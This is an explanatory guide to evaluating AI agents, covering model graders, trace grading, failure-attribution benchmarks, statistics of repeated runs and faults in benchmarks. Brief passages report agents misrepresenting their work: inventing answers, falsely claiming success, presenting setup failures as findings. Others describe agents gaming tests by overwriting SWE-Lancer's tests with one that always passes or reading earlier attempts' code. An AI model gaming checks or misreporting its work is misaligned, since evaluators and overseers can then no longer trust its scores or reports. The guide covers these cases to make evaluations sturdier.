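Part of the disagreement probably arises because the bias is hard to measure. A model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* accounts for this by subtracting a "gold" score based on the consensus of several other models, which works only if those models don't share a bias. The medical study has the same weakness, since it also compares each judge with other judges. It found that the size of the effect depends on how it is measured.

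A constant bias does little harm to a team with one agent and one grader, because it affects last month's score and this month's equally. It becomes a problem when the team compares agents that run on different models. If the shop's grader runs on Claude and the shop moves its agent from GPT to Claude, the score may change even if the agent handles refunds just as well as before. Microsoft's Foundry study had a mild form of this problem, since gpt-4o-mini wrote all the agents' replies and was also one of the five judge models.

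### Grading expert work

The evidence on model graders is considerably worse for professional work, such as planning research or designing a chart, than for tasks like issuing refunds. A reviewer can usually find out whether a refund was correct, but professional work of this kind has no answer that is simply right or wrong.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

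*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader prone to the same mistake would pass the report because it was clear and had a striking result.

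*TASTE* measures this kind of judgement directly. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 prompts, each posing a research problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each prompt, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

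The researchers' first opinions were almost useless as a reference, because before the discussions the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers made after a discussion and with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human accuracy at 77%. A stricter calculation gives 83%, but it uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

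Models were shown 92 pairs of proposals and had to pick the one in each pair that the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and their scores were statistically no different from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the benchmark can show that models are well behind people but can't reliably rank the models.

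Some of the gap arose because the models focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were given the same rubric as the researchers, which said not to. The prompt appeared to drive 42% of the models' explanations when two proposals came from the same prompt, compared with 5% when they came from different prompts. Removing the prompt improved accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy, not far below the human estimate.

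A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the reader's estimate, while Fable wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The criticism is reasonable, and it affects the human figure as much as the model's. The benchmark measures agreement with quick expert opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

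Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). These models can evidently make good research decisions when experiments correct them along the way, but a grader that reads only a proposal gets no such correction.

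### Reducing the errors

**Narrower criteria** help most when people already agree about what is good. Microsoft's judge models matched the experts on relevance and tool calls, where the rubric leaves little room for interpretation, but fell short on intent. Much of the difficulty with intent came from deciding whether a partly fulfilled request should pass, which a rubric can settle in advance. For example, a customer might ask for a refund and a replacement kettle, and the agent might arrange only the refund. Until the shop decides whether that passes, two careful people may grade the reply differently, and the grader will too.

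When a broad criterion is split into narrow ones, success on the easy parts may be mistaken for success on the whole. Hong and colleagues point out that a model can meet 65% of the items in their rubric by succeeding at the easier ones, and that all work at that level would still need revision. The quality of a research proposal may not divide into checkable parts at all.

**Choosing what the grader sees** is often more effective than adding instructions. In kaiqi's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, then asks whether it will be sunny "there". A grader that reads only the second exchange may mark a reply about Paris as irrelevant, so it needs the whole conversation. Graders can also see too much. In *TASTE*, the models used information that the rubric told them to disregard, and removing it worked better than the instruction. Examples of graded work can also mislead graders.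 When Baig and colleagues added examples, some models improved, but others picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Taking a majority vote among several graders can reduce errors if the graders make different mistakes. When three graders are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time, but it is still wrong 20% of the time if they all make the same errors.

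Microsoft's figures suggest that its judge models share many errors. With pass/fail verdicts, two judges agree when both match the experts or both contradict them. If each matched the experts 75.7% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree with each other about 63% of the time. The judges running version 2 agreed 88.9% of the time, so a panel of them would mostly give the same verdict as a single judge.

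This also weakens kaiqi's conclusion that a team with a clear rubric and consistent judges needs only a small set of human labels. kaiqi infers this from version 2 being more consistent than version 1 and closer to the experts, but two versions of one grader are weak evidence for a general rule. Version 2's judges also agreed with each other far more often than with people, so consistency, though useful and easy to measure, can't replace comparison with human verdicts.

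A panel should therefore include models from different companies and preferably exclude the model that the agent runs on. Averaging several runs of one judge is cheaper, but while this reduces the random variation seen in the 100-run test, it does not reduce the judge's biases.

**Tools for checking facts** help when the grader lacks information or can't calculate reliably. In a sample conversation in the Foundry post, the agent gives the distance from Rome to Kinshasa as 5,146.46 kilometres, then as 3,195.64 miles when the user asks for miles. The correct conversion is 3,197.86. An error of this size is unimportant to a traveller but would matter in a refund. A grader that only reads the reply is unlikely to notice it, but could find it at once with a calculator. Tools help much less with questions of judgement, such as which of two research ideas is more promising.

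**A human-labelled sample** is the only one of these remedies that shows whether the others have worked. How the team draws the sample matters, because a random one may contain few bad replies. If the agent is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 100 replies contains about five bad ones. If the grader passes one of those five, its measured false-accept rate is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

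A better method is to sample the grader's passes and failures separately. Suppose the grader passes 69% of a new batch. The shop labels a sample of 100 passes and finds that 91 are good, then labels a sample of 100 failures and finds that 23 are good. The true pass rate is about 0.69 × 0.91 + 0.31 × 0.23, or 70%. Because the labels come from the batch the shop wants to measure, it doesn't have to assume that the grader's old error rates still apply. However, it has to label new samples whenever the agent changes substantially.

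Human labelers should grade alone, without seeing the grader's verdict, and then discuss the cases they disagree on. In *TASTE*, these discussions revealed both differences of opinion about which techniques would work and cases where someone had misread the proposal. If the labelers still disagree afterwards, they should record the case as disputed, because a grader that appears to get it wrong may not have made a mistake.

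## Grading the steps an agent takes

An agent can refund the right amount for a kettle without checking its delivery date. A grader that looks only at the payment will pass the agent, because only the trace shows that it skipped the check. Trace grading scores the recorded steps, so it depends on how complete the record is.

### How a platform records a run

Amazon's graders read traces in OpenTelemetry, an open log format. The developer adds code called an instrumentation library to the agent's software, and it writes a span each time a model or tool runs. AWS's *Understanding input spans* describes two kinds of record. A span holds metadata, such as the operation's name, its start and end times, and the session it belongs to. It can also hold the ID of a parent span, so software can rebuild the run as a tree, with the customer's request at the top and the model and tool calls below it.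 An event holds what went into the model or tool and what came out.

In the kettle run, the payment span shows that the refund tool ran and how long it took, but the £38 amount is in the event. A grader with only the spans could check the order of the tool calls but not the amount. AWS requires both spans and events, and returns an error if a span lacks a required event. It accepts spans from three instrumentation libraries, one for the Strands framework and two for LangChain.

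### Three levels of grading

A grader can score a whole session, one response or one tool call, and each level needs different data:

| Level | What the grader reads | Reference data AWS accepts | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Every message and tool call in the conversation | Assertions, expected tool sequence | Did the customer get exactly one refund? |
| One response | One request, the reply and the steps between them | Expected response | Does the reply state the right amount? |
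| One tool call | The call's inputs and result, and the conversation before it | None | Does the amount match the order record? |

Most of Microsoft's tool-call graders also require the tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and which inputs it takes. A grader needs them to check whether the agent overlooked a better tool.

Grading a whole run and grading its single steps catch different mistakes. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video. It called a scrolling tool with malformed inputs several times, never found the figures and made them up. Both kinds of grader caught the invented answer. Only the whole-run graders caught the poor search and the repeated failures, and only the single-step graders caught the malformed inputs.

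The explanations were less reliable than the scores. One single-step grader gave the invented answer 2 out of 5, but wrote that it "correctly represents" the figures. A team that skims explanations for the cause of a failure could easily have missed that the answer was invented.

### Checking the path

The simplest trace graders compare the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence. They need no judge model. Amazon and Microsoft both offer three versions, and Jinno (2026), in *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, explains Amazon's with short examples:

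- **Exact order:** the agent makes the expected calls in the expected order, and no others.
- **Required order:** the expected calls appear in the right order, but the agent may make other calls as well.
- **Any order:** the expected calls all appear somewhere, and the agent may make other calls as well.

For the kettle, the expected sequence is `look_up_order`, then `issue_refund`. The table shows the results of the three checks on six possible runs. The last column shows the result of checking the final database, which passes if the shop's records contain one refund of £38 and no other change.

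| Run | Tool calls | Exact order | Required order | Any order | Final database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Customer search first | `find_customer`, `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unwanted voucher | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `issue_voucher` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refund first | `issue_refund`, `look_up_order` | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
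| Different look-up tool | `search_orders`, `issue_refund` | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong amount | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` (£380) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the second run, the customer has forgotten the order number, so the agent finds the order through the customer's email address. The agent has served the customer well, but the run fails the exact check. In the third run, the agent refunds the kettle and then issues a £38 voucher that nobody asked for. Both looser checks pass this run because they allow extra calls, whatever those calls do.

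Microsoft's version also returns precision (the share of the agent's calls that were expected), recall (the share of expected calls that the agent made) and F1, which combines the two. These scores don't distinguish the two runs either. Each run made three calls, two of them expected, so each gets a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8.

The wrong amount, £380, passes all three checks because they cover only the tools' names. Microsoft also lets a team add expected inputs, which would catch the error.

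A few specific rules often work better than a complete path. Suppose the shop requires the agent to look up an order before refunding it, refund only the price in the order record, and never issue a voucher unless the customer asks. If either look-up tool satisfies the first rule, these rules grade all six runs correctly. They also work on live traffic. Jinno notes that Amazon's path checks are unavailable there because nobody has written an expected sequence for each conversation. However, the rules catch only the violations the team thought of.

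### Tool graders and the final database

Path checks leave open whether the agent used each tool well. Microsoft has separate graders for four parts of this question:

- **Tool Selection** checks whether the agent chose the right tools and no unnecessary ones.
- **Tool Input Accuracy** passes a call only if its inputs meet six criteria, including the right type, the right format and an appropriate value.
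- **Tool Call Success** looks for technical errors.
- **Tool Output Utilization** checks whether the agent understood the results and used them correctly.

Of the two late refunds in the shop's test run, the fourth grader should catch the one where the model miscounted the days. All four graders could reasonably pass the other, where the look-up tool returned the wrong date, because the agent still chose the right tool, supplied the right order number, received no error and used the date it was given.

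Both runs fail a database check because neither customer was owed a refund, but the check can't show whether the tool or the prompt needs fixing.

The benchmark τ-bench uses a strict version of the database check. It reduces the final database to a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and compares this with the hash of the correct database (*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, 2026). The agent would fail for issuing the unwanted voucher, but also for adding a harmless note to the customer's record if the correct version lacked it.

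A language model that reads the trace is a poor substitute for this check. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), Mistral-24B judged 660 runs on τ-bench tasks and labelled 99% of them failures. Ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to each verdict did no better than chance. Successful and failed runs could end with the same polite hand-off to a human, and the difference was in the database. This test used one fairly small model and one prompt, but the paper cites a wider test with five judges and five prompting strategies, in which the best combination scored only 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

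### Failures that only the trace shows

In the table, the run where the agent refunds the kettle before looking up the order passes the database check only because the kettle happened to qualify. With a 40-day-old order, the same habit would cost the shop money, and a test set of mostly valid requests would rarely expose it. A trace grader can fail the kettle run even though the refund was valid.

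The same applies when an agent reaches a result by breaking a rule. If the shop requires an identity check before any refund, an agent that skips the check will still leave the correct refund in the database whenever the customer is genuine. The 48 runs in *Willful Disobedience* that broke rules and still got perfect scores did so for a similar reason.

Madvil and colleagues' framework fails a whole run by default if any step fails. They acknowledge that this is too crude, because a formatting slip in a long trace may not affect the result. A team can instead record such slips to find patterns, and fail the run only for steps that break a rule or could have changed the outcome.

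The other benefit of trace grading is finding the step that went wrong. When an agent fails 200 test cases, a model that could identify the faulty step in each would save days of reading. Three benchmarks from 2025 tested how well models read traces, two of them by having the models locate the error.

### Finding errors in TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces from agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark and fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. Four annotators with experience in software and log debugging marked 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. A model then received a whole trace and had to identify which spans contained errors and the type of each error.

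The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the span and the type right for 18% of errors on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. Models scored lower on longer traces. The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and three of the eight models couldn't process them.

Madvil and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Deepchecks, repeated the test with newer models. They also tried their own framework, which grades each span separately and adds a few graders for the run as a whole:

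| Method | Research: right span | Research: right span and type | Software: right span | Software: right span and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Deepchecks framework | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

The same model did far better when it read the trace in pieces. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the method, not the model's ability. The gap is large enough that the method must matter a great deal, but the figures probably overstate how completely the framework finds errors. The paper defines its measure as the share of flagged spans that annotators had also marked, so missing an error doesn't lower a grader's score. Flagging spans at random would also be right about 29% of the time overall, because 575 of the 1,987 spans in *TRAIL* contain an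 error. GPT-5.4 did no better than that on the research traces when it read them whole.

The labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed inputs. The annotators blamed the tool's span in two steps and the model's span in the next two, although the cause was the same. A grader that always blamed the model would be marked wrong on half of these steps.

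### Finding the decisive step in Who&When

The task in *TRAIL* is to find every error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the narrower task of finding the error that caused the failure. They call this the decisive error and define it as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several such mistakes, they use the earliest.

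The Who&When dataset has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. GPT-4o tried to name the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake.

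Reading everything at once was the most accurate way to name the agent, at 53.5%. The best method for naming the step was reading step by step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 11.6% for picking a step at random. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. For the one system with enough logs to compare, all three correctly identified which agent caused the most failures. A team could therefore use such a tool to decide which part of an agent to inspect first, but it shouldn't trust the diagnosis of any single run.

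Newer methods have improved on these results. Naagarajan and Streif put the best published step accuracy at 52% on the dataset's automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, and 28% on its hand-built system, whose logs are much longer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a method that outperforms the others it tested on both parts of the dataset. For every method, though, finding the step was still much harder than naming the agent. On other tasks, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the critical step in 53% of failures on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and in 24% on SWE-Bench Pro, where runs averaged 120 steps.

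High scores on this kind of test can come from how people label the data. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail runs. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the convention was to label the step where they gave up.

The researchers replayed the failures to find out how many had a decisive step. After each change an agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the correct result. The first change that made this impossible was the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. If the refund agent pays £380 for the kettle, replaying the run can identify the payment as the decisive step. If it apologizes and ends the conversation without paying anything, the shop could still issue the refund, so the run has no decisive step.

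Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best simple rule, such as "always the first step" or "always the last". On Who&When, the best simple rules score 16% and 12%, so the 52% and 28% are real progress by that standard. A team testing its own error finder can make the same comparison with a few lines of code.

Looking for the last visible error is a common shortcut, but it often identifies the wrong step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that it confuses where a failure became visible with what caused it, and advises attributing the failure to the earliest fault supported by evidence in the trace. If an agent copies the wrong order number and the refund tool rejects the payment three steps later, the error message appears in the payment span, but the copying step is the one to fix.

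### Judging whole runs in AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested the easier task of deciding whether a run succeeded. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset of the runs, two experts agreed about success 89% of the time.

None of the 12 model graders reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each grader passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision of 84%, but they passed only 56% of the successful runs. For example, one check rejected the answer "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because the rule accepted only the park's name.

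These errors changed agents' overall results. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts judged that an agent running on GPT-4o completed 42% of its tasks. The figure was 50% according to a GPT-4o grader and 26% according to the rules. A Qwen agent also ranked above the GPT-4o agent under the rules, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

Side effects were much harder to detect than failure. When GPT-4o mini flagged one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. A shop using such a grader to catch unwanted vouchers would get mostly false alarms, and a rule in code would be far more useful.

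The graders in this study are now old. Giving a grader access to the agent's environment also seems to help. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared graders that only read a trace with graders that could use tools to inspect the environment, and the graders with tools scored an average of 0.13 higher on F1. For the refund agent, this would mean letting the grader query the payment records.

### Gaps in the record

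**Missing spans** are easiest to handle when they cause an error, as they do when AWS finds a span without its event. An uninstrumented tool is harder to notice because it leaves no span at all. If the shop adds a voucher tool but forgets to instrument it, the trace won't show the unwanted voucher, and the run will pass even the exact-order check. Comparing the trace with the payment and voucher records for a few runs would reveal the missing call.

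Benchmarks probably understate this problem because their creators remove poor records. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) started with 1,890 research runs that contained an error and kept 1,000. Its reasons for filtering included missing records, incomplete tool outputs and errors whose source nobody could verify. A team's own traces will include all of these.

**Unsupported tools** can leave a grader without the information it needs even if the trace looks complete. Microsoft lists seven tools with limited support: web search, the code interpreter, SharePoint, Azure's AI search, the Fabric data agent and two versions of Bing search. If a conversation includes calls to any of them, Microsoft advises against using Tool Call Accuracy, which scores tool calls overall, or any of the four graders described above except Tool Selection. Microsoft fully supports functions that its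 customers define, so the shop's order look-up and refund tools are unaffected. The advice would apply if the shop's agent also searched the web for a manufacturer's recall notice.

**Long traces** may not fit in a model's input. In the Deepchecks tests, 23% of the software traces were too long for GPT-5.4 to read whole, and Madvil and colleagues excluded them from its score. A team that does the same loses its longest runs, which probably contain the most errors, so it should report how many it dropped. Grading each span separately avoids the limit, but the grader then lacks context, such as an earlier refund for the same order.

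**Visible reasoning** is the least dependable part of a trace, since what an agent writes may not show why it acted. It can also mislead the grader. In one example from Lù and colleagues, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, a user asked an agent to buy cereal, and the agent only put it in the basket, but the grader wrote that the agent had bought it.

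A shop can test for this by grading the same traces twice, once with the agent's commentary and once with only the tool calls and their results. If runs pass with the commentary and fail without it, the grader may be relying on the agent's account of its own work. Someone should check those runs against the payment records.

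## How many runs a test needs, and when the test itself is wrong

An agent can pass a test case on one run and fail it on the next because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a team that runs each case only once may be measuring luck. In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

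### One success or every success

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its attempts are independent:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

pass^3 = 0.7³ = 34.3%

Anthropic recommends pass@k for products where one success is enough and pass^k where customers expect the agent to work every time. A coding agent can write three fixes and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@3 suits it, provided the tests distinguish working fixes from broken ones. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so pass^3 suits it better. Here, pass^3 is the chance that three customers with the same problem all get the right refund.

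A team can't work out either number from an overall pass rate. An agent that always passes 70 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 30 also has a pass rate of 70%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70% too. The team has to run each task several times, calculate the measure for that task, and then average over the tasks. If c of n runs succeed, the estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

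pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent passes the kettle case in four of six runs. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six runs, and four of those choices contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20%. Every choice contains at least one success, because only two runs failed, so pass@3 is 100%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) applied these measures to 18 models. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times without tools.

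The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right on all four attempts at each of the four variants, 16 answers in total, they averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The top models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. A team should separate these two kinds of failure in its own tests, since a case that fails every time is much easier to reproduce and diagnose.

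The 86% probably understates how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one recent model had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

### Whether a gain is real

A pass rate depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test and partly on luck in each run. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error. For a pass rate p on n tasks, each run once:

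standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a score of 70% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The margin of error is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The margin doesn't include any errors by the grader.

Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt and the score rises from 70% to 75%. If the shop tested the two versions on different sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.3²), or 6.3 points, which is larger than the five-point gain. Two equally good versions would differ by five points or more in nearly half of such comparisons.

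Running both versions on the same tasks usually narrows the uncertainty, because a hard task then counts against both. The result depends on how many tasks changed from fail to pass and how many changed back. All three rows below show a gain from 70 passes to 75:

| Tasks newly passed | Tasks newly failed | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the versions are equally good |
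|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 points | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.3 points | 23% |
| 20 | 15 | 5.9 points | 50% |

The top row gives fairly good evidence of an improvement, and the bottom row gives almost none. A team that records only the two totals can't tell which row matches its results.

Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck on an agent's pass rate. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 50% on the rest. With one run per task, the standard error of its pass rate is 4.6 points. Four runs per task reduce it to 2.9 and ten to 2.4, but more runs can't bring it below 2.0, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. Reducing that error requires more tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) opens with the problem that one model may beat another only because it was lucky in the questions.

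Real agents' scores vary enough between runs for the number of runs to matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs (the typical distance of a run's score from the average) stayed above 1.5 points because of variation in the infrastructure.

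*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates how many full runs of each agent a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain. With the usual 5% significance level, the formula is approximately:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation between runs / gain)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a figure of about 36 runs for a 1-point gain, since halving the gain quadruples the runs needed. These figures are for a benchmark of 500 tasks. If each of the shop's 100 tasks varied as much from run to run, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and the shop would need seven or eight runs of each version to detect a 5-point gain.

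Many published improvements are too small to confirm with the number of runs researchers can usually do. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looks at methods that automatically improve an agent's harness. The middle half of the gains reported in nine papers lay between 1.2 and 6.6 points. Confirming a gain of 6.6 points on the benchmark Terminal-Bench would take 6 independent runs of each method, and confirming one of 1.2 points would take 181. Each run repeats the whole improvement process, so 181 is far more than most teams can do.

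Teams that are just starting can use much smaller tests. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. On 30 tasks, a rise in the success rate from 40% to 80% is about three and a half standard errors, even without pairing results by task.

Some differences in scores don't average out, however often a team repeats the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The shop should therefore run the old and new versions on identical machines, preferably on the same day.

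### Faults in the test

If a test is faulty, more runs only make the wrong number more precise. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices and found flawed tasks in seven, flawed grading in seven, and gaps in how results were reported for all ten.

One of the faults let an agent pass tasks by doing nothing. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The benchmark checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o.

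The shop's own tests could easily have the same fault. If 40 of its 100 cases are requests that the agent should refuse, a check of the payment records will pass all 40 even if the agent crashes on startup. The shop can look for this fault by running an agent that does nothing and reading every case it passes. The shop could fix those cases by also requiring the agent to look up the order and give the customer the right reason for the refusal.

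Other tasks are impossible by accident. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer software, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. A reference solution that passes all the graders is a good safeguard because it shows the task is possible.

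Instructions and graders can also contradict each other. Anthropic describes tasks by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which the instructions told the agent to reach a certain score but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed such faults and gave it a less restrictive harness.

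Answers leak when the agent can reach the grader's files or files left over from an earlier run. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Anthropic found a less deliberate leak in its own tests, where Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the code history of previous attempts. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment, with the answers stored where the agent can't reach them.

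Tests of customer-service agents often need a second model to play the customer, and that model can make mistakes. Suppose that in the shop's test script the kettle arrived 12 days ago, but the simulated customer gives the number of a different order, delivered 40 days ago. The agent correctly refuses the refund, and the grader fails it for not refunding the £38. A simulated customer can also be too helpful and volunteer an order number that the agent was supposed to ask for. The grade doesn't show either mistake, so the team should read the customer's side of the trace as well as the agent's.

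### Audits from 2026

Newer benchmarks still have many of these faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported major faults, which the paper defines as those that make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all the tasks and 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use.

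The auditor is a language model and makes mistakes too. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings. If the same share held for the agent tasks, about 15% of those tasks would have a real major fault that the auditor found. It also misses some faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, an auditor that could read past runs found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently.

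*Veritas* (2026) has firmer evidence about grading, because its researchers confirmed each fault by running the official grader on real inputs:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with the fault | Confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Gives full marks to the reference fix with one piece missing |
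| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 (14%) | Gives different verdicts on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 (9%) | Accepts a damaged output |

The percentages aren't comparable across benchmarks, because the researchers looked for different faults in each. Faults that an agent could exploit on purpose seem to be even more common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found them in all ten benchmarks it audited.

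When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with reported faults, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into agent errors, grader errors, broken tasks and cases without enough evidence to decide. The shop could audit its own test the same way, sorting its 30 failures in an afternoon. It should also read a sample of the passes, because an audit of failures can't find runs that the grader wrongly passed.

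### Why a development set wears out

The cases a team uses while improving its agent are its development set. Scores on this set become less trustworthy the more often the team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts that each have a true pass rate of 70%. On 100 tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average, by luck. If the shop keeps that prompt and reports its score, it will claim an eight-point improvement, but the prompt's true pass rate with new customers will still be 70%.

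Tuning can also produce real but narrow gains. After reading the failed traces, the shop might add a line about cracked kettles to the prompt. The kettle case now passes every time, and more runs of it will only confirm that, but the agent may handle a cracked teapot no better than before.

A held-back set guards against both problems. The shop could set aside 100 of its 300 cases at random, keep their scores and traces from whoever edits the prompt, and run them only before a release. Near-duplicates should go into the same set. If two almost identical kettle cases were split between the sets, a prompt change that helped only with those cases would raise both scores and look like a broader improvement. If the agent scores 85% on the development cases and 71% on the held-back ones, 71% is the better estimate of how it will do with customers.

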